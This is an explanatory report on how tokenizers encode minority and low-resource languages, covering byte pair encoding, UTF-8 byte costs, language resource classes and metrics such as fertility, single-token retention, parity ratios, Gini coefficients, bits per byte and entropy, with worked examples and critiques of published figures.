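# Measuring how tokenizers and language models treat minority languages: metrics, tools, gaps and standards

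## What does a tokenizer do, and why does it matter for small languages?

A large language model predicts text by computing a probability for each possible continuation of the text so far. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. The model takes in these numbers rather than the letters or words themselves. When it generates text, it puts out numbers from the same list, which the tokenizer turns back into writing.

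Developers fix the tokenizer before they train the model, and one tokenizer usually serves every language the model covers. The size of the vocabulary is limited because the model must store learned numbers (parameters) for every entry. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, which took up roughly 590 million of each model's 1.27 billion parameters. The languages therefore have to share a limited number of entries, and text in a language with few entries breaks into more and shorter pieces than English text does.

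### Byte pair encoding on a corpus of four words

Most developers build the vocabulary with byte pair encoding (BPE), which *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard. Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a data compression method, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split text into subword units. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any word outside them. But of 100 rare items that Sennrich and colleagues examined in their German data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, most of which a system could translate or copy piece by piece.

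Their published code runs on a corpus in which *low* occurs five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. The program splits each word into letters and adds an end-of-word mark, written here as a raised dot. The starting vocabulary is therefore ten letters and the mark. The program then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols. The pair *e* + *s* occurs in *newest* and *widest*, so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. Two other pairs tie with it for the highest count, and the code takes the one it counted first. It joins *e* and *s* into a new symbol, *es*, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. Ten rounds give the following merges.

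| Round | Pair | Count | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now has 21 entries, the 11 starting symbols plus one for each merge. The developer chooses only the number of merges. *Newest* and *low*, the two most frequent words, are single tokens. *Widest* takes three (*wi*, *d*, *est·*), and *lower*, the rarest, takes four (*low*, *e*, *r* and the end mark). A word that never occurred in the corpus can still be split into few tokens if it shares parts with frequent words. For example, *lowest* becomes *low* and *est·*.

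Suppose the corpus also contained the Basque word *etxe* ("house") once. Each of its pairs has a count of 1, so the ten merges stay the same and *etxe* comes out as five tokens, one for each letter and one for the end mark. If merging continued, *widest* and *lower* would become single tokens first, and *etxe* would become one only in round 19. The algorithm merges the most frequent pairs in the training text first, whatever the language, so when the number of merges is limited, rare pairs are never merged.

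Real tokenizers apply the same procedure to gigabytes of text, and the mix of languages in that text determines which strings enter the vocabulary. Meister and colleagues aimed to cover 31 languages, but English web text still made up 37% of the 25 gigabytes they drew from, while Tamil accounted for about 17 megabytes. Other algorithms choose entries differently. Unigram, for example, starts with a large set of candidate strings and removes those that contribute least to the likelihood of the text. It also depends on frequency, and Alqahtani and colleagues argue that all these methods favor frequent forms and handle low-resource languages and specialist terms poorly.

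### UTF-8 and the fallback to bytes

Sennrich and colleagues started from letters, but most current tokenizers start from bytes. A byte is the basic unit of computer storage and has 256 possible values. UTF-8, the encoding used by about 99% of websites, stores each character in one to four bytes. The basic Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte. Cyrillic, Greek, Hebrew and Arabic letters take two, as do most accented Latin letters, such as the Welsh *ŵ*. Tamil, Tibetan, Bengali and most Chinese characters take three, as do Latin letters with a dot below, such as the Yoruba *ẹ*. Emoji and some rare characters take four.

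The English word *Tamil* has five letters and takes five bytes. The language's own name, தமிழ், is also encoded as five characters (three consonants, a vowel sign and a mark that silences the last vowel), but it takes fifteen bytes. The length of a whole sentence in bytes depends on both how many bytes each character takes and how much each character conveys. In FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences translated into just over 200 language varieties, Meister and colleagues found that sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali.

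A byte-level tokenizer starts with all 256 byte values in its vocabulary and merges them into characters, syllables and words. It can therefore encode any text. Where no longer entry fits, it uses single bytes, so தமிழ் may take fifteen tokens, three for each character, none of which means anything on its own. Some tokenizers start from characters and use bytes only for characters they lack, which has the same effect on an unfamiliar script. Text can be impossible to encode only if some byte values are missing from the starting vocabulary. Meister and colleagues report that this is a common construction fault, and they found it in tokenizers they had trained on English alone.

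### Minority languages and low-resource languages

A minority language is one that a smaller part of a country's population uses. A low-resource language has little digital text or annotated data, however many speakers it has. Many languages are both, so writers often treat the terms as equivalent, but a language can be either one without the other. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compare Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the sites that supply training text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. Javanese speakers are a very large minority in Indonesia, while Icelandic is the majority language of a small, wealthy country.

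To see how common such mismatches are, Khanna and Li scored 7,613 languages on social strength (number of first-language speakers and transmission between generations) and on digital presence (web pages, Wikipedia, datasets, models and archives), then divided each scale at its median. About 27% of languages fell in the upper half for strength and the lower half for presence, while 6% showed the reverse. Khanna and Li describe the first group, roughly 2,000 languages, as having millions of speakers, but being in the upper half does not show that, since only a few hundred languages in the world have even one million. Their finding that speaker numbers do not determine digital presence does not depend on this claim.

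"Low-resource" is a loose label. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 papers on natural language processing (computing with human language) and found the label or a similar one applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds poor data quality to the definition, citing languages such as Swahili and Burmese, for which the existing data often represents the language and its culture badly.

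The best-known scale for grading languages comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how many labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for a task) and how much unlabelled text each language has.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
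| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Greenlandic, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Maltese, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Cebuano, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Hungarian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Researchers still cite these classes, but the scale is dated. Joshi and colleagues counted labelled datasets from two catalogues, regardless of size, and measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, whereas developers now train models mostly on web crawls. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for regrading languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and notes that Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3. A language in a middle class can also lack resources for some tasks.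 Bengali, in class 3, has datasets for sentiment analysis and translation but, according to *Structural Silence* (2026), remains badly served in technical areas such as understanding code.

Massoud and Ahmadi propose replacing the older classes with a score from 0 to 100 for 8,168 languages, based on corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel text. Nearly 74% of languages score below 10. Among the 1,882 languages that appear in both schemes, the median score rises from 7.7 in class 0 to about 95 in the top class, so the old ordering has held up better than the old counts. One weakness of the new index is that it records whether a corpus collection includes a language, but not how much text the collection has in that language.

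### What a poor fit can cost

Speakers of a language that the vocabulary covers badly face three possible harms. The most direct is higher prices. Commercial model providers charge by the token, so if a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same content, a request costs three times as much. These premiums vary widely with the language and the tokenizer.

The same ratio reduces how much text a model can take in at once, because its context window holds a limited number of tokens. The models that Meister and colleagues trained had a window of 2,048 tokens. A tokenizer with no Bengali entries, using one token per byte, would fill that window with five average Bengali sentences from FLORES+. Commercial models have far larger windows, but the proportion lost is the same.

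The third harm, worse performance, is harder to establish. It is plausible because a model trained on a set number of tokens gets less text in a language that breaks into many pieces, and has to assemble words from fragments. Stanford HAI reports that most major models underperform in low-resource languages. But these languages also have the least training data, and a weak model attracts few users and little investment, which keeps the data scarce. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that the tokenizer is at fault. To separate the causes, researchers have to change the tokenizer and hold everything else fixed, and experiments that do so have produced conflicting results on how much it matters.

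### Intrinsic metrics, downstream performance and bits per byte

An intrinsic metric is a score computed from a tokenizer and a text alone. The average number of tokens per word, for example, takes seconds to compute on an ordinary computer. Downstream performance is how well a model that uses the tokenizer predicts text or does tasks such as answering questions. Measuring it requires a trained model, and comparing tokenizers fairly requires a separate model for each. Meister and colleagues trained 123 models to study 54 tokenizers. Intrinsic metrics could avoid this training if they can be shown to predict downstream performance.

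Papers differ in what they call "intrinsic". *Apples to Apples?* (Yang, Wilcox and Arnett, 2026) uses the term for any score computed from a model's probabilities without a task. Studies of tokenizers, including that of Meister and colleagues, use it only for scores that don't involve a language model, and treat the model's success at predicting text as an outcome.

The standard measure of that success is bits per byte (BPB). A model gives each token a probability, and the cost of the token in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. For a text of *b* bytes that the tokenizer cuts into *n* tokens,

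BPB = −(1/*b*) × Σ log₂ P(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens and each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. Lower is better.

The measure is useful because it divides by bytes instead of tokens. Take the twelve bytes of *newest lower*. One tokenizer cuts them into three tokens, to which its model gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, for a total of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 bits. Another cuts them into six tokens, each with probability 1/4, for a total of 12 bits. The first model averages 3 bits per token and the second 2, so a per-token score ranks the second model better even though it needed more bits for the same text. Per byte, the scores are 0.75 and 1.0, which correctly ranks the first model better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that the token count depends on the tokenizer but the byte count does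 not. Meister and colleagues advise counting the bytes of the original text, because some tokenizers normalise characters as they read them and the decoded output can have a different length.

BPB works within one language but misleads between languages, because the same content takes a different number of bytes in each. If a model needed 200 bits to encode the same sentence in each of three languages, then at the average lengths in FLORES+ its BPB would be about 1.6 in Chinese, 1.3 in German and 0.6 in Bengali, although it had predicted the content equally well. Yang and colleagues trained models on matched text in ten languages and found that languages needing more bytes tended to have a lower, and so seemingly better, BPB (rank correlation −0.94). They recommend comparing languages by the total bits for each sentence of a parallel corpus.

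Even within one language, BPB is less neutral than many papers assume. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider a model that has learned nothing and gives all *V* entries in its vocabulary the same probability. Each token then takes log₂ *V* bits, and BPB is log₂ *V* times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token and reduces the number of tokens, but the two effects do not cancel out. The untrained model's BPB is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries on English web text, about 117,000 on Russian and only 504 on Hindi. Differences in BPB therefore depend on both the tokenizer and the model, and some of the difference exists before training begins. BPB is still a sound measure of which tokenizer and model pair encodes a text in fewer bits, but it is a poor guide to task scores. Across 85 tokenizers and four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and code,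 the strongest correlation Schaeffer and Koyejo found between BPB and task scores was −0.30.

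## How is the cost of encoding a language counted?

The cost of a text is the number of tokens the tokenizer splits it into. Longer texts take more tokens in any language, so researchers divide this number by the text's length in words, characters, bytes or sentences, or by the number of tokens that another tokenizer or another language needs. Even with the same tokenizer and the same sentences, the choice of divisor can change which of two languages has the higher cost. In the formulas below, a text has *t* tokens, *w* words, *c* characters and *b* bytes.

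### Tokens per word and words kept whole

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = *t* / *w*

The term *fertility* comes from statistical machine translation, where it means the number of words in the translation that one original word produces. Ács (2019), in *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary*, applied it to the multilingual version of BERT, a Google language model with one vocabulary of 119,547 entries for 104 languages. BERT's tokenizer cuts the Hungarian word *elvégezhetitek* ("you can carry it out") into six pieces, giving it a fertility of 6. Ács found average fertilities from 1.16 in Galician to 2.85 in Telugu. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, used the metric to compare multilingual BERT with models built for single languages. Later papers often credit Rust and colleagues with the metric, although their paper cites Ács.

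In *Evaluating Tokenizer Performance of Large Language Models Across Official Indian Languages*, Tamang and Bora (2024) describe a fertility of 1.0, one token per word, as the ideal. Kamali (2026) argues in *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream* that a higher value can be better in a language that builds long words out of meaningful parts, provided the tokens match the parts. The Turkish *evlerden* ("from the houses") consists of *ev* (house), *ler* (plural) and *den* (from). One tokenizer may split it into those parts and another into *ev*, *lerd* and *en*. Both splits have a fertility of 3 and 2.67 bytes per token, so metrics based on token counts can't distinguish them.

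An average also hides how unevenly a tokenizer treats different words. Take two invented tokenizers and a text of ten words. One cuts every word in two. The other keeps nine words whole and breaks the tenth into eleven pieces. Each produces 20 tokens, a fertility of 2.0. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, introduced the single-token retention rate (STRR), which separates the two. For a list of *n* words,

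STRR = 100% × (number of words on the list that become one token) / *n*

The first tokenizer scores 0% and the second 90%.

Nayeem and colleagues measured STRR for six widely used tokenizers, using lists of 1,000 common English words and their translations. The tokenizers kept the great majority of the English words whole, and Hindi had the lowest STRR in all six. The Chinese results show most clearly what fertility fails to measure. All six vocabularies contain many whole Chinese words, although the fertility figures suggest that they cover Chinese poorly. Chinese had the highest fertility of the four languages for which the team measured it, with 1.82 to 2.40 tokens per word in news text against 1.22 to 1.27 for English. Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest Chinese fertility of the six and one of the two highest Chinese STRRs.

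Before STRR was named, Rust and colleagues had already computed the proportion of continued words, which is the share of words in a text that the tokenizer splits into two or more tokens. STRR on the same text is one minus that share. Nayeem and colleagues instead compute STRR on a word list, where each word counts once, while in running text a frequent word counts every time it occurs. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), an open toolkit for tokenizer metrics, computes STRR on running text, so its values are not comparable with theirs. Word lists also represent actual text less well in languages with rich word endings. A Turkish list would contain *ev* ("house"), but Turkish texts are full of forms like *evlerden* ("from the houses"), and a tokenizer can keep *ev* whole but split *evlerden*.

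### Characters, bytes and a baseline tokenizer

Two other metrics avoid words altogether:

characters per token = *c* / *t*

compression rate = *b* / *t*

A higher number of characters or bytes per token means fewer tokens for the same text. Neither metric has a recognised inventor. Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval* that researchers have long used compression rate as the default proxy for tokenizer quality. The two metrics can give opposite impressions of the same tokenizer. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on mostly English web text in 2019, gets 0.6 characters and about 1.5 bytes per token on Chinese, according to Chiu. It produces more tokens than characters but fewer than bytes, because each Chinese character takes three bytes.

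*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) defines "compression rate" as the length of a text in any unit, not only bytes, divided by its number of tokens. The paper reports its results in sentences per token, with a typical value of 0.0275, or about 36 tokens per sentence. If that figure were misread as bytes per token, it would mean about 36 tokens per byte.

Normalised sequence length has a worse naming problem. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, introduced it as a comparison between two tokenizers on the same text:

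normalised sequence length = *t* with the tokenizer under test / *t* with a baseline tokenizer

A value of 0.8 means 20% fewer tokens than the baseline. Chiu uses the same name for *t* / *c*, the number of tokens per character, with no baseline. A value of 0.2 would therefore mean 80% fewer tokens than the baseline in the original sense, but it would be an ordinary result for English in Chiu's.

The original version depends heavily on the baseline. Wangchuk and Gonsalves (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Tokenization Algorithms for Low-Resource Language Dzongkha*, trained tokenizers for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, on 27 million characters of text. Their best one scored 0.059 against GPT-2's tokenizer and 0.11 against that of GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model. The scores differ because GPT-2 needed about 17 times as many tokens as the Dzongkha tokenizer, and GPT-4o about 9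 times as many.

When researchers compare tokenizers on the same text, dividing the token count by words, characters or bytes gives the same ranking, because the text has a fixed number of each. A tokenizer that uses a quarter fewer tokens scores a quarter lower on all three measures. Comparisons between languages are harder because the divisor changes with the language.

### Parity with English and the Gini coefficient

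Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, dealt with this by counting tokens in translations of the same text. The parity ratio of a language is

parity = *t* in that language / *t* in English

On a parallel corpus, this is called the token premium. Petrov and colleagues computed it over 2,000 sentences of FLORES-200, the predecessor of FLORES+. *Inherited Weights* (2026) applies the same formula to 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, on the grounds that every version has the same content.

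The premium depends on English as well as on the other language. Suppose a sentence takes 12 tokens in English and 24 in another language. If a developer improves the tokenizer's English vocabulary so that the English version takes 10, the other language's premium rises from 2.0 to 2.4, even though its version still takes 24. The premium can also fall because the English version takes more tokens. It is therefore safer to publish the token counts along with the ratio.

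The Gini coefficient has no reference language. Economists use it to measure how unequal incomes are, and Foroutan and colleagues credit its use for tokenizers to Meister, who included it in the TokEval toolkit. If *n* languages have costs *k*₁ to *k*ₙ, with mean μ, then

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ| / (2*n*²μ)

The sums run over all pairs of languages. The result is 0 when every language has the same cost and cannot exceed 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three languages and 0.97 for thirty. Meister recommends computing each cost as tokens per line of a parallel corpus. Foroutan and colleagues did so for 30 languages and found 0.064 for a standard BPE tokenizer and 0.007 for a variant that always chooses the next merge from the language it currently compresses worst. The variant's fertility was slightly worse, at 4.08 tokens per word compared with 3.99 for standard BPE, so a tokenizer can make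 tokens per line more equal across languages without reducing tokens per word.

The Gini coefficient can be low even when one minority language needs far more tokens than the others. Suppose that 29 of 30 languages need 40 tokens for an average sentence and the thirtieth needs 120. The coefficient is only 0.06, about what Foroutan and colleagues measured for standard BPE. Reports therefore need to give token counts for individual languages alongside the coefficient.

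### An invented sentence in three languages

The table below applies these formulas to an invented sentence and its translations into two invented languages. Language A has a Latin alphabet with a few accented letters and uses six long words for the sentence. Each letter in Language B takes three bytes, as Tamil letters do.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 6 | 8 |
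| Characters | 50 | 55 | 48 |
| Bytes | 50 | 58 | 130 |
| Tokens | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Fertility | 1.20 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Characters per token | 4.17 | 2.29 | 1.20 |
| Bytes per token | 4.17 | 2.42 | 3.25 |
| Cost against English, per word | 1.00 | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| Cost against English, per character | 1.00 | 1.82 | 3.47 |
| Cost against English, per byte | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Cost against English, per sentence | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

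B scores better than A on bytes per token (3.25 against 2.42), but the same sentence takes 40 tokens in B and 24 in A, which is 3.33 and 2.0 times as many as in English. The Gini coefficient for the three languages is 0.25 on tokens per sentence and 0.12 on tokens per byte, so switching to bytes roughly halves the measured inequality without changing any token counts.

The difference comes from the byte premium, the number of times more bytes a language needs than English for the same content. The two premiums are linked:

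token premium = byte premium × (English bytes per token / that language's bytes per token)

For B this is 2.6 × 1.28 = 3.33, and for A it is 1.16 × 1.72 = 2.0. The first factor reflects how many bytes the language and its script take up, and the second reflects how well the tokenizer compresses those bytes. Bytes per token captures only the second, but both affect what the user pays.

Extra bytes lower the ratio of tokens to bytes, which makes a language look more efficiently encoded, as they do for B. Writers on these metrics sometimes get this bias backwards. Chiu avoids bytes in the parity ratio because they would "penalize multi-byte scripts", and Meister gives a similar warning.

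Counting per word overstates the difference between A and English. A's sentence takes twice as much to encode as the English one, but 3.33 times as much per word, because it has six words and the English has ten.

### GPT-2 on Japanese and Russian

The same effect appears in Chiu's test of 24 tokenizers on 15 languages, which used 100 Wikipedia articles in each language. GPT-2 averaged 91.1 tokens per word in Japanese and 1.63 in English, so Japanese looks 56 times worse. Per character, Chiu reports a ratio of 8.8. Most of the gap between the two ratios comes from how words are counted rather than from the tokenizer, because Japanese is written without spaces between words and Chiu counts any text between two spaces as one word. Multiplying tokens per word by characters per token gives the approximate length of these "words", which is about 60 characters for every tokenizer, the length of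 a sentence or a long clause.

Chiu's abstract contrasts the figure of 56 with a gap of less than 4 reported for newer tokenizers such as Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma-2. However, 56 is a ratio per word, while the figure of about 4 is a ratio per character. Per word, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 still use 28 and 26 times as many tokens for Japanese as for English. Per character, the ratio for GPT-2 is 8.8. The newer tokenizers therefore reduced the gap by a factor of about two on either scale.

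The highest ratio Chiu reports is for GPT-2, with 14.9 times as many tokens per character for Russian as for English. Chiu attributes this to poor coverage of Cyrillic, but the figure cannot be right. A Cyrillic letter has two bytes, so Russian can hardly take more than two tokens per character. GPT-2 averages 5.05 characters per token for English in Chiu's tests, so the ratio can hardly exceed about 10.

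Chiu's own chart of characters per token gives a much lower value. GPT-2 gets 1.0 on Russian and 5.0 on English, so Russian needs about 5 times as many tokens per character. The published Russian ratio is too high by about the same factor, 2.7 to 3.0, for the other tokenizers as well, including Gemma-2, whose vocabulary is five times the size of GPT-2's. Such a constant factor could come from a difference in text length but not from a fault in a tokenizer. Chiu allotted about 50,000 characters to each language and notes that the formula then reduces to the plain ratio of token counts. Most likely, the program computed this plain ratio even though the Russian sample was nearly three times as long as the English one.

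The same check changes other results. GPT-2's ratio falls from 8.8 to about 7 for Japanese and rises from 6.6 to about 8 for Chinese. Gemma-2 appears to encode French in fewer tokens than English, with a ratio of 0.9, but it gets 4.2 characters per token on French and 5.2 on English, so French needs about 1.2 times as many tokens per character. The problem seems to affect only the parity ratio, since Chiu's other five metrics compare a text with its own length.

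A parallel corpus rules out this kind of mistake. Its sentences match one to one, so the plain ratio of token counts is correct however long each translation is. With unrelated texts, the researcher has to correct for length, and a failed correction can go unnoticed because the results still look plausible. Chiu used unrelated texts because translated sentences often keep traces of the original language. Native Wikipedia articles avoid this problem, but they differ in subject and style from one language to the next.

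Even a correct ratio per character does not measure how many tokens the same content takes in different languages, because a Chinese character conveys far more than a Latin letter. Chiu's figures for Qwen2.5 are 1.7 characters per token in Chinese and 3.5 in German, so Chinese takes about twice as many tokens per character. But the average FLORES+ sentence is 124 bytes in Chinese and 159 in German, which is a little over 40 characters in Chinese and slightly fewer than 159 in German. The Chinese sentence therefore takes roughly 25 tokens and the German one roughly 45. The estimate is rough because it combines two kinds of text, but the gap is wide enough that German very likely takes more tokens for the same content.

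Foroutan and colleagues tried to correct for texts that are not translations of each other by using a conversion factor for each language. They measured how many bytes an average FLORES+ sentence takes in each language and used the results to set compression targets on ordinary web text. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.040, whereas using a small parallel corpus brought it down to 0.007. They think the factors transferred badly because web text covers different subjects from FLORES+, and the size of this difference varies by language.

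### Where "word" fails

Fertility and STRR both require a word count, and for many languages no simple program can produce one. Thai, for example, has no spaces between words. Chiu reports 53.9 tokens per word on Thai for GPT-2 and 10.9 for Gemma-2, but these "words" are often whole phrases. Gemma-2 still encodes Thai in about a fifth as many tokens as GPT-2, but neither figure can be compared with the figures for English.

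Tibetan and Dzongkha share a script in which a dot separates syllables and a space usually marks the end of a phrase or clause. A program that splits at spaces therefore counts phrases, and one that splits at dots counts syllables. To count words, Wangchuk and Gonsalves used a set of 180,000 Dzongkha words separated by hand. The three algorithms they tested split 27%, 13% and 9% of the words into two or more tokens. The best of them, Unigram, had a fertility below 1.0. Rust and colleagues give 1 as the minimum, which holds for most tokenizers in languages that put spaces between words, because those tokenizers do not let a token cross a space. Wangchuk and Gonsalves joined the words into one string before tokenizing it, so a token could probably cover two short words. In a language written this way, 1.0 is not the minimum fertility, and it is not an obvious target either.

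STRR can fail in a less visible way. In Chiu's results, GPT-2 keeps 32% of Chinese words whole and only 3% of Hindi words. But GPT-2 needs more than one token for the average Chinese character, so the items counted as whole Chinese words can hardly be Chinese words. They are presumably numbers, Latin letters and punctuation marks that stand between spaces. Chiu warns that STRR does not measure whole words in Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

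Two studies can report very different fertilities for the same tokenizer and language. For Qwen2.5 on Chinese, Nayeem and colleagues report 2.40 tokens per word and Chiu reports 12.1. Most of the difference comes from how they divide the text into words. Nayeem and colleagues' "words" average 1.7 characters, about the length of a Chinese dictionary word, while Chiu's average about 20. Nayeem and colleagues do not explain how they separated the words. They find only 0.71 characters per token, compared with Chiu's 1.7, possibly because they inserted spaces, which add tokens.

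Expert annotation does not make word counts consistent across languages either. Ács counted words in Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts that linguists have annotated for grammar. The annotators treated word endings as separate words in Japanese but not in Korean, although the two languages build words in similar ways. This gives the Japanese texts more words and so a lower fertility.

Counting words by spaces is misleading even in languages that use spaces consistently, because an agglutinative language packs many meaningful parts into one word. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (Karthika, Patra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "is going", which is three words in Hindi (*jā rahā hai*) and one in Kannada (*hogutiddane*). The paper counts 25,643 words in the Hindi version of the FLORES-200 sentences and 15,001 in the version in Malayalam, which is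 strongly agglutinative. If a tokenizer used the same number of tokens for both, Malayalam's fertility (tokens per word) would be 1.7 times Hindi's. When the paper groups Hindi words that form one unit of meaning, such as a noun and its case marker, the Hindi count falls to 18,980, close to Marathi's 19,046.

The distortion can be larger between minority languages. Karthika and colleagues found that Jingpho has more than 3.6 times as many space-separated words as Shan, another language of Myanmar, in the same sentences. Jingpho uses the Latin alphabet with frequent spaces, while Shan writers, like Burmese ones, mostly put spaces between phrases. With equal token counts, Shan would have more than 3.6 times the fertility of Jingpho, and a reader could easily mistake that for poor tokenizer support for Shan.

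### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on the question. Foroutan and colleagues and Meister both recommend using sentences from a parallel corpus to compare languages.

| Question | Metric | Text it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What do speakers of a language pay, and how much text fits in the context window? | Tokens per sentence, also as a ratio to English | Parallel corpus |
| How unequal are the costs across a set of languages? | Gini coefficient over tokens per sentence | Parallel corpus |
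| Which of several tokenizers encodes one language in the fewest tokens? | Any count, or normalised sequence length against a named baseline | The same text for every tokenizer |
| How many tokens will a training corpus of known size contain? | Bytes per token | Text similar to the corpus |
| Does the vocabulary contain a language's common words? | STRR | A word list |
| How finely does a tokenizer cut the words of one language? | Fertility | Text with reliable word boundaries |

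Whether any of these numbers predicts how well a model will perform is a separate question.

Two details of the calculation can change a result even when the unit is right. The first is the method of averaging. Meister computes compression rate as total length divided by total tokens, so that short texts do not weigh too heavily, but computes fertility as the mean of each text's own ratio. In an invented corpus, a heading of 2 words takes 8 tokens and an article of 98 words takes 147. Their fertilities are 4.0 and 1.5, which average 2.75, but dividing all 155 tokens by all 100 words gives 1.55. A collection of short texts, such as headings or chat messages, can therefore have a much higher fertility in one tool than in another.

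A tokenizer that doesn't fall back to bytes may replace characters it lacks with a single "unknown" marker. This lowers the token count, but the model never receives the replaced text. Petrov and colleagues show the percentage of unknown tokens next to each token count on their project page. Any comparison that includes such tokenizers needs this percentage too, because a low count can mean either that the tokenizer fits the language well or that it lost text.

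## What do the metrics beyond token counts measure?

Two tokenizers can split a text into the same number of tokens but in very different places, and the other intrinsic metrics describe these differences. These metrics fall into four groups. Each group needs a different kind of data, which determines the languages it can cover.

| Property | Metrics | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of token use | Entropy, Rényi efficiency, vocabulary utilisation, Zipf-based measures | Plain text |
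| Word structure | MorphScore | Words divided into their meaningful parts |
| Script integrity | Character split rate, boundary crossing, round-trip fidelity | Plain text in Unicode |
| Sharing between languages | Vocabulary overlap, Jensen-Shannon divergence, token alignability | Text in both languages, and for alignability parallel sentences |

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) casts doubt on whether any one of these metrics alone can predict how well a model will do. They can still reveal faults that a token count misses.

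### How evenly a text uses the vocabulary

Let *p*(*t*) be the share of a text's tokens that are the vocabulary entry *t*. Unigram entropy is

H = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

Entropy is highest when all entries occur equally often. A text that uses four entries with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if the shares were equal.

Rényi entropy adds a parameter α that controls how much the most frequent tokens count, and Rényi efficiency divides the result by its maximum for a vocabulary *V*:

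H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) × log₂ Σ *p*(*t*)^α

Rényi efficiency = H_α / log₂ |*V*|

As α approaches 1, H_α becomes ordinary entropy. With α = 2 and a vocabulary of eight entries, the example text has a Rényi entropy of 1.54 bits and an efficiency of 0.51. *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (2023) proposed the metric as a predictor of translation quality and found that α = 2.7 worked best. The paper's software uses 3 by default, while Meister reports results for 2, so published efficiencies are comparable only if they use the same α.

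Vocabulary utilisation is the share of vocabulary entries that occur at least once in the text, which is 4/8 or 50% in the example. It depends heavily on the length of the text. A corpus of 2,000 sentences with 40 tokens each contains 80,000 tokens, so it can use at most 62.5% of a 128,000-entry vocabulary, however well the vocabulary fits.

*Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023) introduced a related metric, average token rank. It ranks vocabulary entries from most to least frequent and averages the ranks of all tokens in the text. A low average means that a few entries make up most of the text. One of the paper's tokenizers, with 120,000 entries for six languages, scored 5,919 on Chinese and 1,513 on English. Chinese needs many entries just for its characters, so its higher score does not show that the tokenizer serves Chinese better.

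These metrics can detect a language that has fallen back to single bytes. The five characters of தமிழ் (*Tamil*) have the following bytes, in the usual notation of two hexadecimal digits each:

| Character | Bytes |
|---|---|
| த | E0 AE A4 |
| ம | E0 AE AE |
| ி (vowel sign) | E0 AE BF |
| ழ | E0 AE B4 |
| ் (vowel-silencing mark) | E0 AF 8D |

With one token per byte, E0 and AE account for ten of the fifteen tokens. Unigram entropy is low, at 2.4 bits, and stays low in longer texts because nearly every Tamil character begins with one of two byte pairs.

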